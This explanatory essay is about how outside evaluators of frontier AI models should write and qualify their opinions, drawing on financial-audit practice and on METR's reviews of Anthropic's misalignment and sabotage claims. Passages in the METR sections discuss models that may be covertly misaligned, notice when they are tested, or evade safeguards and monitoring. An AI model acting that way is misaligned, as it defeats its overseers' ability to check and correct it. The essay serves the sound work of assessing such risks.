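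The code also calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model already assessed. The second is for a company that has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still hasn't found anyone qualified. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible in a field with few evaluators, but a company may fail to find one because it offers five days of access and demands a veto. A regulator should ask to see the terms before it accepts that no one was available.

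The code requires that outside evaluators get adequate access, information and time, but it leaves much of the detail open. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the code's phrases correctly, black-box access with minimal information could satisfy the lowest of its three standards. The code is firmer about publication after a model's release. Signatories commit to giving some outside evaluators free access for research, and may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. An evaluator could ask for the same deadline in a private contract.

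*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. Until then, evaluators in Illinois will depend on what developers agree to. Even afterward, an annual audit will miss many release decisions, since METR evaluated or reviewed at least five Anthropic models in 2026. Evaluators will still need a contract that gives them access to a model before its release.

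## Write the opinion and state its limits

After testing, the evaluator has to decide what conclusion its evidence supports and how much to weaken it because of anything the evaluator couldn't see. Financial auditors have standard forms of opinion for this. AI evaluators don't have to use those forms, but the distinctions behind them apply well to AI evaluations.

### The four forms of opinion

In an unmodified or "clean" opinion, the auditor says that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor says the same "except for" a particular problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor says the accounts as a whole are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

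The choice among the last three depends on whether the auditor found a material error or couldn't get enough evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means that it could affect the accounts as a whole.

| | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

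A restriction that keeps an evaluator from evidence it needs is a scope limitation, and the right opinion depends on how large a gap it leaves. In the invented hacking case, suppose the model solved 41 of 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and the evaluator has no other doubts. If five tasks wouldn't run, the model could have solved at most 46, so the evaluator can still give a clean opinion. If ten wouldn't run, the model could have solved 51, so the evaluator should qualify the opinion by excepting those ten tasks. But if the developer forbids any harness except its own, a better one might turn any of the 59 failures into a success. That gap is pervasive, so the evaluator should disclaim an opinion.

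In that last case, saying that the claim holds "subject to the limitations of the harness" would sound like a qualified opinion but tell the reader nothing about whether the claim is true, because the exception covers the whole question.

When a company restricts auditors' access to evidence, the auditors first ask it to lift the restriction and look for another way to get the evidence. If both fail and the gap is pervasive, they resign where practical and otherwise disclaim an opinion. For an AI evaluator, a published disclaimer is usually better than a quiet resignation, because the public may never hear about the resignation.

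### What the wording promises

An auditor giving reasonable assurance makes a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the accounts are fair," while one giving limited assurance reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. To give reasonable assurance on a bank's loan-loss allowance, the auditor might read individual loan files, test the default data and make a separate estimate. For limited assurance, the auditor would mostly ask managers how they set the allowance and check that it moved in line with the bank's lending.

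The weaker wording is risky for an inability claim. An evaluator that had only interviewed two of the developer's engineers could honestly write that it saw nothing to suggest the model can solve 50 tasks. An evaluator should therefore state what it did and how likely it was to notice a model that was over the threshold. If it thinks its work would reveal only 40% of such models, that figure is more useful to readers than the phrase "limited assurance." If the model scored 47 while losing its notes in long runs, the evaluator has seen evidence that the model might be able to solve 50 and can't use the weaker wording at all.

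### Why the opinion needs two verdicts

Financial auditors give an opinion on the accounts and don't publish their guesses. If a fire destroys a bank's loan files, the auditor may have to disclaim an opinion, even if they privately think the bank's allowance for loan losses is about right. An AI evaluator has more reason to share its best guess, because someone has to decide, on whatever evidence exists, whether to release the model or keep using it. But the evaluator should keep that guess separate from its opinion on whether the developer's evidence establishes the claim.

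Suppose a developer uses a worthless test that calls every model safe, and of its next ten models, only the tenth is unsafe. An evaluator who has good evidence of its own but reports only whether each claim is true will agree with the developer about the first nine. The developer will reasonably conclude that its test works, and may stop paying for outside checks before the tenth. An evaluator who reports only that the test is worthless will give the same warning about all ten, so readers can't tell which model to worry about.

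METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim about misalignment contains both verdicts. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without detection. Anthropic also claimed that severe, undiscovered misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from misalignment in only some situations is low. It argued that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned, but called this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment was undiscovered and affected all situations.

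Anthropic gave four reasons for calling that kind of misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It judged that each reason alone would make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a flaw. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic listed among its limitations, is that models may notice tests more often than it believes. That could have distorted both the latest alignment tests and the earlier experience.

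Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and they described their review for METR as "relatively lightweight." Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

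A reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably credit the safeguards. The reason for the agreement also determines how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail, and a 1% chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.04%. If the next model has a 30% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises thirtyfold to 1.2%, even though the alignment training and safeguards are no worse. The real increase would probably be larger, because a more capable model would also be better at evading safeguards.

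An agreement that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to be renewed for each stronger model. METR's review appeared 97 days after the date it covered, when METR had already published its evaluation of a newer model, Mythos 5.1. In an audit, a gap in the evidence this pervasive would probably have led to a disclaimer of opinion. The review is still useful because METR labeled its agreement a best guess and described how little it had seen.

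### How METR rates a developer's argument

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR rated 16 of Anthropic's claims on three dimensions. Adequacy of information means that Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and left out nothing it could easily have provided. Analytical rigor means that the reasoning supports the claim and conveys how strong the evidence is. Agreement means that METR believed the claim, based on the report or on other sources.

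METR used three grades for the first two dimensions. "Sufficient" means that it found at most minor problems. "Non-critical" means that it found at least one significant problem that did not much affect the main conclusion. "Critical" means that it found a problem severe enough to make it "significantly disagree" with that conclusion. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It gave no critical grades, but graded the central claim, that Claude Opus 4 contributed very little to catastrophic risk, as non-critical for both rigor and information.

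The grades come with explanations of how much each problem matters, so a reader who disagrees can see which reason to dispute. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 samples, might let the model work reliably for an hour. It still called this a minor issue because such a harness was impractical and hour-long software tasks were probably far below the level needed for dangerous sabotage.

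The scheme nearly separates two verdicts, whether the developer's conclusion is right and whether its report supports that conclusion, but the top grade, "critical," combines them. If METR knew from other sources that a model was safe, it might never grade even a very poor argument as "critical," because it would still agree with the conclusion. The two verdicts differed in the staff-survey case, where METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the developer's report did not adequately support that conclusion. An evaluator could fix this by grading the evidence as if the developer's report were the only source, then stating separately whether it believes the conclusion.

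The grades also describe the argument after the developer has improved it. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR disclosed this, and other evaluators should too, because the earlier count is better evidence of the quality of the developer's own checks. METR also suggested that Anthropic state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what could overturn the conclusion.

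### Can the reader see who supplied each input?

Two proposed formats would make evaluation reports more complete. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations for each item. The card includes "obsolescence criteria," or changes that would make the results out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning or use in a new setting.

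Staufer and colleagues gave 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 a score of 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they covered each item. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and how they tested it (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were selected and paid (0.15). Thirteen reports had nothing on access or resources, and 17 had nothing on selection or payment. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that explained why it had not been reviewed would still get full marks on the review item.

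McCaslin and colleagues designed *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) to help developers report their own chemical and biological tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge the tests' quality. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge existing reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* did with three reports that predated the standard.

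Neither audit cards nor STREAM fully solves the problem of dependence on the developer. A reader of an audit card can learn that the evaluator had ten days and no payment, but still not know whether the evaluator or the developer wrote the prompts. STREAM works best when the developer supplied nearly everything and says so. It was not designed to distinguish the developer's inputs from those an outside evaluator added later.

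METR's reports do better on this point. In its full review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR listed public and nonpublic evidence separately and noted that it had not collected its own time-horizon estimates specifically for the review. It used the same division in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR named the main inputs that came from Anthropic and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit the text. Dividing evidence into public and nonpublic is still too coarse on its own, because it puts a developer's public system card in the same category as METR's own public measurements.

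An evaluator can combine the formats by using an audit card for the terms of the work, STREAM for a biological or chemical test, and the dependency register for the source of each input. The report should also identify the exact document and period it covers. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3, and told readers which of its two reviews to consult. For its pilot with four developers, METR reported an assessment window of February 16 to March 16, 2026.

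### Two sample opinions

Both samples concern the developer's claim that its model solves fewer than 50 of 100 hacking tasks with 20 million tokens per task. In the first, the contract limits the evaluator to the developer's harness.

> We reproduced the developer's result after correcting three marking errors. Our best guess is that the developer's inability claim is true as worded, but its evidence does not establish it. We give limited assurance that the scores are correct for this harness, and none on the inability claim. We give no opinion on whether the model would stay below 50 tasks in another harness, because the developer did not let us use one. We tested the release checkpoint with safeguards off, on all 100 tasks, with up to 160 million tokens per task. We did not fine-tune the model. It solved 41 tasks with 20 million tokens and 47 with 80 million or more. Both are lower bounds,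 and we can't give an upper bound. The developer supplied the harness, prompts, checkpoint, human baseline and threshold, and its contractor wrote the tasks. We checked the marking by hand. This opinion expires three months after release. We would reopen it if the developer retrained the model or let us use a second harness, if anyone reported a valid score of 50 or more, or if transcripts turned out to be missing.

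In the second sample, the evaluator also builds its own harness.

> The claim is true as worded in both harnesses we ran, but the developer assumed an unreasonably small budget. In our opinion, the model exceeds the threshold of 50 on a budget that serious attackers can afford, so the developer's evidence does not establish that the model is safe without stronger safeguards. We ran the same checkpoint and tasks in the developer's harness and ours, with up to 160 million tokens per task and no fine-tuning. Our main result uses our own harness and prompts, but we rely on the developer for the checkpoint, human baseline and threshold, and on its contractor for the tasks. Our range is 52 to 56 tasks solved, though an attacker with better methods might solve more. We give reasonable assurance that the model can solve at least 52 of these tasks, because people inspected every success. We give none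 on its upper limit, or on whether it is better than the average apprentice, whose score could be anywhere from 44 to 56. Our finding that this checkpoint can solve 52 tasks does not expire, but the top of the range expires six months after release. We would reopen this opinion if the model had seen leaked answers to three or more of the 52 tasks, a larger study moved the apprentices' average, anyone reported a valid score above 56, or the developer retrained the model.

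The first opinion is a disclaimer with a best guess, and the second is adverse. The evaluator can give more assurance in the second both because it did more work and because it is reporting successes, which people can inspect. If the model had leveled off at 30 tasks in both harnesses, the evaluator could have supported the claim, but probably with only limited assurance, since an untried method might still have done much better.

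### Are heavily qualified reports any use?

A company's board or a government minister who has to make a decision may see a page of exceptions as a refusal to help. Long lists of caveats sometimes protect the evaluator more than they inform the reader. Busy readers may also remember only that the evaluator "agreed," especially if the developer repeats that part in its own summary.

Investors notice when a financial auditor issues a qualified opinion because most companies get clean ones. If evaluators applied the same standards to AI today, nearly every opinion on an inability claim would need some qualification, so a board would learn very little from the label alone.

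Auditors should rank the qualifications by whether they could change the decision. In the first sample, the ban on other harnesses could change it and so belongs in the opening paragraph, while a typing error in one task description can go in an appendix. Qualified verdicts can also be short. In the first sentence of its executive summary on automated research, METR said both that the risk was low and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

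Leaving out the limits would also make it harder to improve evaluations. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. This matters more as evaluators get access to more information that the public can't see. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. It says it wants them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions, which they wouldn't do by writing only "we agree."

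Even a disclaimer can help with a decision if the evaluator says what evidence would resolve it. Given the first sample, a board could release the model on the company's own servers, watch for misuse and keep the option of withdrawing it. It should not publish the weights yet, because that can't be undone. Running the 100 tasks five times each in a second harness would cost only about $5,000, and the board could ask for that test before it decides about the weights.
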